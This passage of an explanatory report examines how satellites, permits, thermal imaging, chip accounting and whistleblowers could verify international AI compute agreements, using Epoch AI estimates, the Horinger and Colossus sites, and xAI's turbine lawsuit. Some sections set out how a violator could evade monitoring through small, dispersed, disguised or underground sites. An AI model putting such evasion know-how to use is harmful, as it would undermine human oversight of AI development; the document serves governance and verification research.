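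The United States had adopted rules that would have given satellite alerts legal force. The EPA's 2024 "super-emitter" program allowed certified outside groups to report leaks of at least 100 kilograms an hour, which is close to the smallest leak the best satellites can detect. The operator would then have had five days to start an investigation and 15 to report the result. In 2025 the EPA postponed the program until January 2027. That September it also proposed ending greenhouse gas reporting for most industries and suspending it for oil and gas until 2034. Without company reports, researchers could still measure emissions from a gas field, but they would have no official figure from each operator for comparison.

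By contrast, the European Union's 2024 methane regulation requires oil, gas and coal companies to measure their emissions, and oil and gas companies to find and repair leaks. As adopted, it also requires importers to show from January 2027 that fuel under newer contracts comes from producers with equivalent monitoring. Limits on the methane intensity of imported fuel are to follow. Like the EU's deforestation law, the regulation uses loss of access to a large market as the sanction, so it could reach producers in countries whose own governments ignore alerts. Its effect will depend on whether importers can trace gas to its producers after it has been mixed in a pipeline.

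### What the atmosphere shows about national totals

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries report their greenhouse gas emissions in national inventories. Governments calculate most of the figures by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as the tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas that each tonne typically releases. An inventory can therefore be wrong if the activity data are false or the factor does not fit the country's equipment.

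Atmospheric scientists work backwards from measured concentrations to estimate emissions. They start with a map of estimated emissions and use a weather model to predict the concentrations those emissions would produce at each station or under each satellite pass. They then adjust the map until the predictions match the measurements. Britain and Switzerland publish comparisons between these adjusted estimates and their inventories. A large and persistent difference can show officials which part of an inventory to re-examine.

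The method works best for synthetic gases such as CFC-11. Methane also comes from wetlands, so researchers have to separate natural emissions from human ones, often using the same inventories they want to test. Carbon dioxide is even harder to check because plants and soils exchange more than ten times as much carbon with the air each year as people release by burning fossil fuels. A small error in estimating that exchange can hide a large error in a national total. Wind also carries gas across borders, which makes small countries with few stations especially hard to assess.

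Carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel are relatively easy to calculate from records of fuel sales. For most countries this calculation is more accurate than any estimate from the air. Atmospheric checks are more useful for methane, because a few faulty valves or an unlit flare can make the standard emission factor badly wrong.

Even a proven error would not necessarily breach the Paris Agreement. Each country sets its own target, and expert reviewers are supposed to be non-punitive and respect national sovereignty. They can recommend improvements to a country's inventory, but no body can fine the country for a bad one. Many countries also report too rarely to allow a comparison. New Energy World cites an estimate by the research group Ember that 89% of methane emissions from coal mines in 2023 did not appear in that year's reports to the UN climate convention.

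## 2023 to 2026: what satellites show about AI data centers

In 2024 researchers disagreed about how much satellites could reveal about AI computing. Wasil and colleagues put remote sensing first among their ten methods for verifying an AI agreement. They expected satellites to identify specialized cooling units and thought infrared images were especially promising for finding concealed sites, because the heat from large numbers of chips is hard to hide. Late that year Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued, according to the Federation of American Scientists, that images reveal little about the type or number of chips in a building or the power they use.

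The two views partly concern different tasks. Wasil and colleagues were thinking mainly of finding hidden sites, while Heim and Pilz doubted that anyone could measure the computing inside a known one. Analysts have since published estimates for about a hundred data centers, enough to judge fairly well whether such measurement is possible. The estimates are much weaker evidence on whether hidden sites can be found, because most of the owners didn't try to hide them.

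### How analysts find a data center

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI. Its *Methodology* describes a search that usually starts with text, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another organization's database. For example, Epoch AI's analysts learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, they looked through satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large new buildings and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts also find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

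A data center resembles a warehouse from above, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation that connects the site to the electricity grid. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, are boxes lined up beside the building, some with visible exhaust stacks. A substation in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered with equipment and cables, while in China it is often in its own building. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

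Free Sentinel-2 satellite images, with 10-meter pixels, can show when land clearing starts and when roofs go on. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which analysts buy from commercial providers.

Permits are the other main source. Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air permit, and the application may include the number of generators, the owner's name and blueprints. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centers increasingly install less backup than that. Permits also describe plans, which can change. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and a satellite image showed the pause.

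### From cooling towers to H100-equivalents

The size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use, because that power ends up as heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it covers. The rest of the calculation has three steps:

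IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak performance per chip ÷ peak performance of an H100.

The cooling overhead is above 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The factor of 1.74 covers the memory, networking and other hardware that accompany each chip. Epoch AI takes it from one of Nvidia's server designs and applies it to other makers' chips.

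A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling model. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from these the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permitted figure equals 211.7 megawatts, within 1% of the model's estimate.

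The match supports the estimate of cooling capacity, but not an estimate of IT power. Epoch AI attributes 79 megawatts of IT power to each building at Omaha, and an overhead of 10 or 20% is too small to explain the difference between that figure and 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. Some of the seven towers may be spares or cool other buildings. An analyst who assumed that all seven ran at full capacity for one building would overestimate its IT power by more than a factor of two.

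Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 megawatts means between 71 and 140. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95% range would need a factor of about 1.7. The seismic methods used in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests had uncertainty factors of 1.5 to 2, which made them too imprecise to show whether a single test near the limit had exceeded it.

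Even the factor of 1.4 may be optimistic, because Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit the reference data used to check it, and models usually do worse on new cases. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

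Independent clues can narrow the range. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that one substation could supply about 150 megawatts because it was roughly the same size as another with that planned capacity. The local utility's plans confirmed this. The method can go wrong if a substation also serves neighboring customers.

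Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. At Fairwater, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and their model estimated the building's power use at 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because no building of that size could use that much power. At a smaller site, the same mistake could produce a believable estimate.

The model does not work on Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious outdoor fans but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. That may be true of the largest sites, but for now a building without visible cooling units could hold a large amount of AI computing.

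### The same power, different amounts of computing

Estimating a data center's chips from its power requires information that images cannot provide. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from estimates of what the owner had bought by the time the building opened. The estimates below show how much the type matters. The last row is from *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's profile of a site in Inner Mongolia, and the others are from its database.

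| Data center | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

New Carlisle has the most IT power of any known AI data center but only about three quarters of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing, because US export controls keep its Huawei chips less efficient than Colossus 2's Nvidia chips.

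A treaty that capped power would therefore restrict China's computing much more than America's. The seismic threshold proposed in 1960 had a similar flaw, since a given magnitude corresponded to a far smaller explosion at the Soviet test site than in Nevada. Negotiators could instead cap computing and estimate it from each country's power and typical chips. But a country could then exceed the cap by installing better chips than its rivals believed it had.

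Heim and Pilz were therefore right about the type and number of chips, which analysts still have to infer from sales and company statements, but too pessimistic about power capacity.

### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

When Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of all the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how many AI chips exist, so Epoch AI calculates the total from its own estimates of chip sales.

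Owners have not necessarily hidden the rest, since Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many data centers under 100 megawatts get little press coverage, and together they could hold a lot of computing power. Data on China are especially thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization that uses Epoch AI's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

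The 46% is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI had public information that a treaty monitor searching for violations would lack, since a government building a secret site would publish nothing. Companies announce their data centers to attract investors and customers, and many American local governments publish permits online. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that state and local rules still keep some construction records out of public view.

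The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are well suited to finding data centers from scratch, since even very large ones can look too generic. Epoch AI's experience in Madison County shows that a rough location is sometimes enough to find one. Similarly, a tip was enough for outside experts to identify Iran's plant at Natanz. Small or concealed computing sites are even harder to find.

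### Fans, vapor and parked cars

A data center that looks finished from outside may have no computers in it yet. Huawei's campus at Horinger shows how analysts judge whether a building is running. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines the campus's three zones, which contain nearly identical three-story buildings.

They first ruled out the North zone. An image from August 2026 shows one building with three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another with no visible cooling. Modern AI servers draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so these buildings are unlikely to house many of them. The West and South zones had four apparently complete buildings with rows of cooling units on the roofs. Using the model, they estimated the combined capacity of these four buildings at 286 megawatts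 of IT power.

The best evidence that a building was running was colored "ghosts" around its cooling fans. A satellite camera can record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different position in each color, while a stationary fan looks sharp. Another clue was water vapor condensing above a cooling tower.

In Epoch AI's profile, a June 2025 image shows Building 1 complete, with ghosts on some of its fans, so the analysts classed it as operational. An image from 5 March 2026 shows vapor above its towers. Building 4 had new towers that day but no visible vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. By 12 May it had fan ghosts and cars parked in front, and they classed it as operational. Building 5 followed on 18 August.

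For Building 2, the analysts relied on a local government's announcement that the building had passed a completion filing around 23 September. They allowed three months for installing servers and estimated that the building would open on 22 December.

Each of these signs is weak alone. Cars show only that people are probably at work. Vapor is easier to see in cold air, so its absence from a single image means little. Turning fans show that the cooling system is on, but they would also turn during a test or with only some of the servers installed. A violator could also run the fans in an empty building to make it look busy, but would have little reason to do so under a treaty that limited capacity.

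The images do not show how many server racks are in use, so Epoch AI multiplied its capacity estimates by 76%, the reported share in use across the whole Horinger district. That gave 170 megawatts for the three buildings already running. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing for a four-month delay between sale and use, to infer that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

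Their estimate for Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That interval is too wide to show whether Horinger would comply with a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site. The estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, which has about 14 times as much capacity.

### Checking a company's announcements

Satellite images are more conclusive when a company has made a specific claim about the outside of a building. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it was building the region's largest data center at Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with images of the site.

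The first claim was accurate. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth.

On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But on 3 April, large parts of the site were still bare ground, without foundations. Images from late May and June show workers still covering the foundation layer, and the steel frame seems to have neared completion only in August. If Khazna meant the frame, the announcement was about four months early, though it may have meant something else by "steel structures".

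The opening date also slipped. In October 2024 Khazna promised that the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, which was ambitious because data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April Khazna expected to finish an "initial project phase" in December 2026. In November 2025 the builders were still working on the roof.

Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress. Under an agreement that capped computing, owners would instead have a reason to describe a working data center as unfinished. Analysts can refute exaggerated progress with images of a bare foundation. To show that a supposedly unfinished data center is working, they would need evidence like that from Horinger, and an owner could withhold some of it by leaving a crane and building materials on the site.

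### What heat adds

Thermal images could provide better evidence that a site is running, because they show warm equipment directly. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes the London company's service for investors. Its images can show which chillers and substations are active. The company says they can often reveal the start of a data center's operations days or weeks before the owner announces it.

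SatVu's main published example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards in some parts of the site, and SatVu describes other parts as dormant. The company did not name the site, but the *Space.com* article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale has a bitcoin mine that draws about 700 megawatts.

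The bitcoin mine in this image was well known, enormous and out in the open, so the image does not show whether infrared could find concealed data centers. Bitcoin mines are also a likely source of false alarms, because they give off the same kind of heat as AI data centers and have similar electrical equipment. A thermal image can show that a building's cooling system is under heavy load, but an analyst still has to find out what the machines inside are doing.

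Coverage has also been poor. SatVu had no working satellite when it released the Rockdale picture. HotSat-1 had taken it before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu hopes eventually to have enough satellites to observe a site up to 20 times a day. SatVu advertises round-the-clock oversight "regardless of weather", but clouds block thermal infrared, so even a large fleet would have gaps.

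Frequent thermal images might show whether a data center was nearly idle or close to its limit, which optical images cannot show. This would help to verify an agreement to switch off some capacity. Analysts would first need to calibrate the heat signal at sites where they knew the power use, much as American and Soviet scientists calibrated their measurements of each other's nuclear tests in 1988.

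### Turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The gas turbines at xAI's data centers are the clearest case so far of overhead images leading to action against an AI company. On 31 March 2025, a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 turbines in Memphis. Complaints followed, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines, within the permitted 15, in a satellite image from 19 October.

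The October count is evidence that xAI was keeping to the permitted number of turbines in Memphis, but it does not show how much they were running or what they emitted. The company had also been installing more turbines a short distance away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data center, Colossus 2. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's suggestion that xAI put them across the state border "possibly to get faster approval". An analyst who watched only the Memphis site would have seen compliance improve and missed the growth in the total number of turbines.

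In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI over the Southaven plant. According to the complaint, as summarized in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the plant by then had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. The NAACP alleges that xAI installed them between August and December 2025 without the required air permits.

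This dispute was about the turbines' legal category, so counting them could not settle it. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines would not need permits. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. The Soviet Union had similarly defended the Krasnoyarsk radar by claiming it belonged to an exempt category. A photograph can show that a turbine is on a trailer, but a court has to decide whether a 495-megawatt power plant built this way is legally mobile.

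The US Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, but on 19 October 2026 the federal district court ruled that it had no right to end a citizens' lawsuit on its own authority, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, the group behind the Memphis photographs, represent the NAACP. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted, and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She also confirmed that the Clean Air Act allows the NAACP to sue, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026). xAI is now part of SpaceX, which has not commented publicly on the ruling.

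The case can proceed, but the court has not yet decided whether xAI must pay or install pollution controls. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for a violation lasting a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum for a year would be about $1.2 billion. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a site the size of Colossus 2 costs about $36 billion, so even the larger penalty would be about 3% of the investment.

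Enforcement was also slow compared with AI training. The October rulings came more than ten months after the last turbines named in the complaint were installed. A developer with 1.1 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about six hours.

The Memphis case went faster partly because the limit was a simple number. In Southaven, a state regulator had approved what the company was doing, and the federal government then tried to stop a private group from challenging it. Similar evidence from above led to very different responses, as it did in Brazil under different presidents.

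### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not identify its user. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret arrangements, and several customers can share a building. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this identification "speculative". Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* profiles a Chinese site even larger than Horinger, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, and describes the chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". An agreement that limited each developer's total computing would need contracts or billing records to show how much each one was using.

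Satellite images also don't show whether a data center is training models or serving customers, so this information comes from companies and their employees. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek is building a data center in Inner Mongolia and plans to equip part of it with at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips. Unnamed insiders said the company would use the chips to answer users' requests and did not intend, for now, to train models on them. Detecting a switch to training would require an informant, an inspection or a check built into the chips.

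## 2025 and 2026: how small a hidden computing site can be found

Most of the data centers that analysts have measured from satellite images are very large, and few of their owners were trying to hide them. A country that secretly broke an AI agreement might use a much smaller site. In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten try to estimate the size at which each detection method stops being useful. They conclude that outsiders can find most undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building.

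### From cooling towers to air conditioners

The comparison below uses the rule of thumb that each H100-equivalent draws about a kilowatt.

| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 | large arrays of towers or chillers | other data centers, the biggest bitcoin mines, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | other data centers, bitcoin mines, chip factories, paper mills |
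| 1,000 | 1 | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 | a few outdoor condensers | millions of ordinary businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten analyze the three smaller sizes in detail but say little about the largest, 100,000, except that such a site would be difficult to conceal. The upper figure of 150 megawatts comes from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which adds the power for servers and networking to the 70 megawatts that the chips draw.

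The clue to a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. The computers would fit in about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of big towers beside a small building should therefore stand out. But that 3% is still roughly 175,000 buildings, so an analyst would have to judge the size of the towers as well as spot them.

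Electricity records would also help at this size. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Bitcoin mines and factories would make the list of sites to check longer, but investigators could still work through it. However, they would need the host country's utilities to cooperate, and the records would miss sites that generate their own power.

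Both clues are weaker at 1,000 H100-equivalents, where the chillers are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, like those at a hospital or mid-size office. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings, or about 2.5 million buildings. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but these still don't show what an ordinary air conditioner is cooling.

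Infrared images might also help identify a data center. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly.

### What one small test can prove

The 10-megawatt limit for satellites rests largely on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program to recognize data centers in images taken from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

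Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If there were ten, a classifier that missed a quarter of them on average would still find all ten about 6% of the time. As with the record of nuclear inspections, ruling out a miss rate above 10% at 95% confidence would take 29 detections in a row.

The four misses are weak evidence too. A classifier that found half of small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range.

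The test is even less informative about a real search. Clymer could score the program only on sites he already knew were data centers, so the test did not measure how well the program finds sites that have been successfully hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten also report no false-alarm rate. Without one, a perfect hit rate means little, because a program that flagged every building would also achieve it. They acknowledge that the limit depends on a single open study and that intelligence agencies might find smaller sites.

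### Counting chips instead of buildings

Investigators can also look for missing chips by subtracting the number they can trace to known owners from the number produced. The remainder is the most that unknown owners could be hiding.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this check to Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company. The other 4.5 million included 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million held by smaller companies or unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million untraced. They give their figures in chips, but the total closely matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents.

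A million H100-equivalents would be enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000. To rule out one site of 10,000, the accounting would have to be accurate to within 0.05% of the total. The public estimates are far less accurate than that. In April, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the unassigned category by about 1 million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026), as much as the whole remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect.

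Epoch AI derives most of the estimates from chipmakers' revenue and analysts' guesses about who bought what, and none is a count of individual chips. *AI Chip Owners* also tracks who owns the chips, not where they are. A listed company could still keep some of its chips at an undeclared site, so the remainder is an upper limit on hidden stocks only if the known owners are honest.

Smuggling shows how many chips can go missing from the records. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways:

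- Indictments and news reports allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases, Epoch AI put the total at about 530,000.
- Journalists had counted dealers in China's gray market and asked how much they sold. Multiplying dealers by sales, and allowing for chips that bypassed them, gave about 700,000.

The two methods roughly agree, but both ranges are wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of it.

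The global calculation can also be done for a single company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia surveyed the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The allegation that the other 50,000 went to China is unproven. Trade statistics can show similar gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

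Accounting for chips gets harder as production grows, because the same percentage error means more chips could be missing. Epoch AI estimates that the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of the total that Koopmanschap and Barten started from.

An agreement could stop that growth by requiring every new chip to be tracked from the factory to a monitored site. Investigators would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. Tracking works equally well for chips destined for small sites.

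### A training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents

The size of site that matters depends on how much computation a violation requires. The length of a training run is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved).

An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common precision for training. At 40% of that peak, 10,000 H100s would need about 293 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The peak is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same run would take about 146 days if the chips still achieved 40%, but training is harder to keep stable at that precision. The table uses 16-bit arithmetic and 40% of peak throughout.

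| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |

If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a violator would need a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents to exceed it within a year. That is roughly the smallest site satellites can find if the owner isn't hiding it. But the strictest published proposal sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which a single container of 100 H100-equivalents could exceed in under ten months.

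A limit of 10^26 operations on training runs already seems too high to cover the most capable systems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

The computation needed for a given level of capability is also falling as developers find better training methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year, or 49 days at the 10,000-chip site, and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, or 8 days.

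A violator could instead use a smaller site and still take 293 days. The required size would fall from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 1,700 after one year and 280 after two. It would reach 100 after just over two and a half years, at which point satellites would have nothing distinctive to detect. Progress may be slower for a secret project, because leading developers keep many of their methods private and some methods may work well only at large scale. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the required size would reach 100 in just over four years.

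Better hardware also reduces the heat. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will use 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2028. At that rate, the computers at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw only 4.4 megawatts, which is in the range where Clymer's sample had no sites.

A fixed compute threshold therefore keeps the relevant sites large enough to find, but each year more capable AI can be developed below it. Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves would keep the restriction meaningful, but monitors would soon have to find sites too small to recognize from orbit. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that banning some kinds of research might slow the fall in required computation, but they leave open by how much.

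### Several sources and their shared blind spots

Monitors can partly compensate for weak satellite evidence by adding other sources. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, electricity records 40% and informants 30%. If the three fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all of them miss the site is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The combined chance of detection is then 79%, although no single source has more than a 50% chance. This assumes that investigators follow up an alarm from any source, even though this means checking more false alarms.

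If 30% of hidden sites are invisible to all three sources, and the sources do well enough on the other 70% to keep their average success rates the same, the chance of a miss rises from 21% to 35%. Adding more sources that also cannot detect those sites could never bring it below 30%.

Small size can create such a blind spot. A small site needs less cooling and electricity, employs fewer people and attracts less press coverage, so evidence from satellites, utilities and informants weakens at the same time, even though the three methods work differently.

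In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six sources of evidence that they consider largely independent. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement, because a determined violator could evade them. But evasion can attract attention, since hiding a data center usually raises its cost and involves more people who might talk.

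A hidden project is much easier to detect when many people work on it. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. The real odds could be lower, because colleagues who share loyalties or fear the same punishment don't decide independently. Baker and colleagues also expect that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs, which would weaken whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence gathering.

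Strong checks in one place cannot make up for weak ones elsewhere. Suppose monitors would catch 95% of violations inside declared data centers but only 40% of hidden sites. A violator who knew this would build a hidden site, so the chance of catching them would be 40%. Baker and colleagues note one exception, in which a violator combines small breaches in several places, each too minor to detect.

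### Very large, unusual and dispersed sites

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a more optimistic view of detection, arguing that the largest projects are very hard to keep secret and that comparisons with the Manhattan Project are therefore misleading. In July 2025, the Stargate site in Abilene had about 3,000 workers from several organizations. The site covers 3.5 square kilometers, and its cooling equipment is easy to see from orbit.

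Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The two judgments are compatible, because Abilene is at least ten times larger, with about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's argument does not fully reassure, because a violation would not require a site as large as Abilene. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month, and many recent models needed less compute than that.

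Underwater data centers have received more attention than their likely importance justifies. Teague and colleagues consider them a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, mainly because the hardware used in large training runs needs constant repairs. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Satellites would have little chance of seeing an underwater site once it was running, but they could observe the ships and shipyards needed to build it.

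Teague and colleagues think underground sites and ordinary industrial buildings are more plausible hiding places. Excavation can leave visible traces, as it did at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant. Seismic sensors can detect underground activity, but they have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to check a suspected site rather than search a whole country.

NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) identifies AI training as one of the most promising early uses of data centers in orbit, because training can tolerate interruptions and communication delays. Governments already track objects in orbit, so they would probably know that such a data center existed. Finding out what it was computing would be much harder, since inspectors could not easily visit.

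Dispersed computing is a more direct challenge to searches for buildings. If developers can train a model across many small clusters, a hundred sites of 100 H100-equivalents could do the work of one site of 10,000, much as many small clearings in Brazil could add up to a large loss of forest. For now, companies have little commercial reason to spread training so thinly, because links between sites add costs and points of failure. Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two years.

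A violator would have other reasons to spread its chips across more sites, but it would still need the same number of chips and probably more people to maintain them. Baker and colleagues therefore think that whistleblower programs and records tracking each chip from the factory could still work where searches for individual sites would fail.

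## 2023 to 2026: what proposed AI agreements take from earlier regimes

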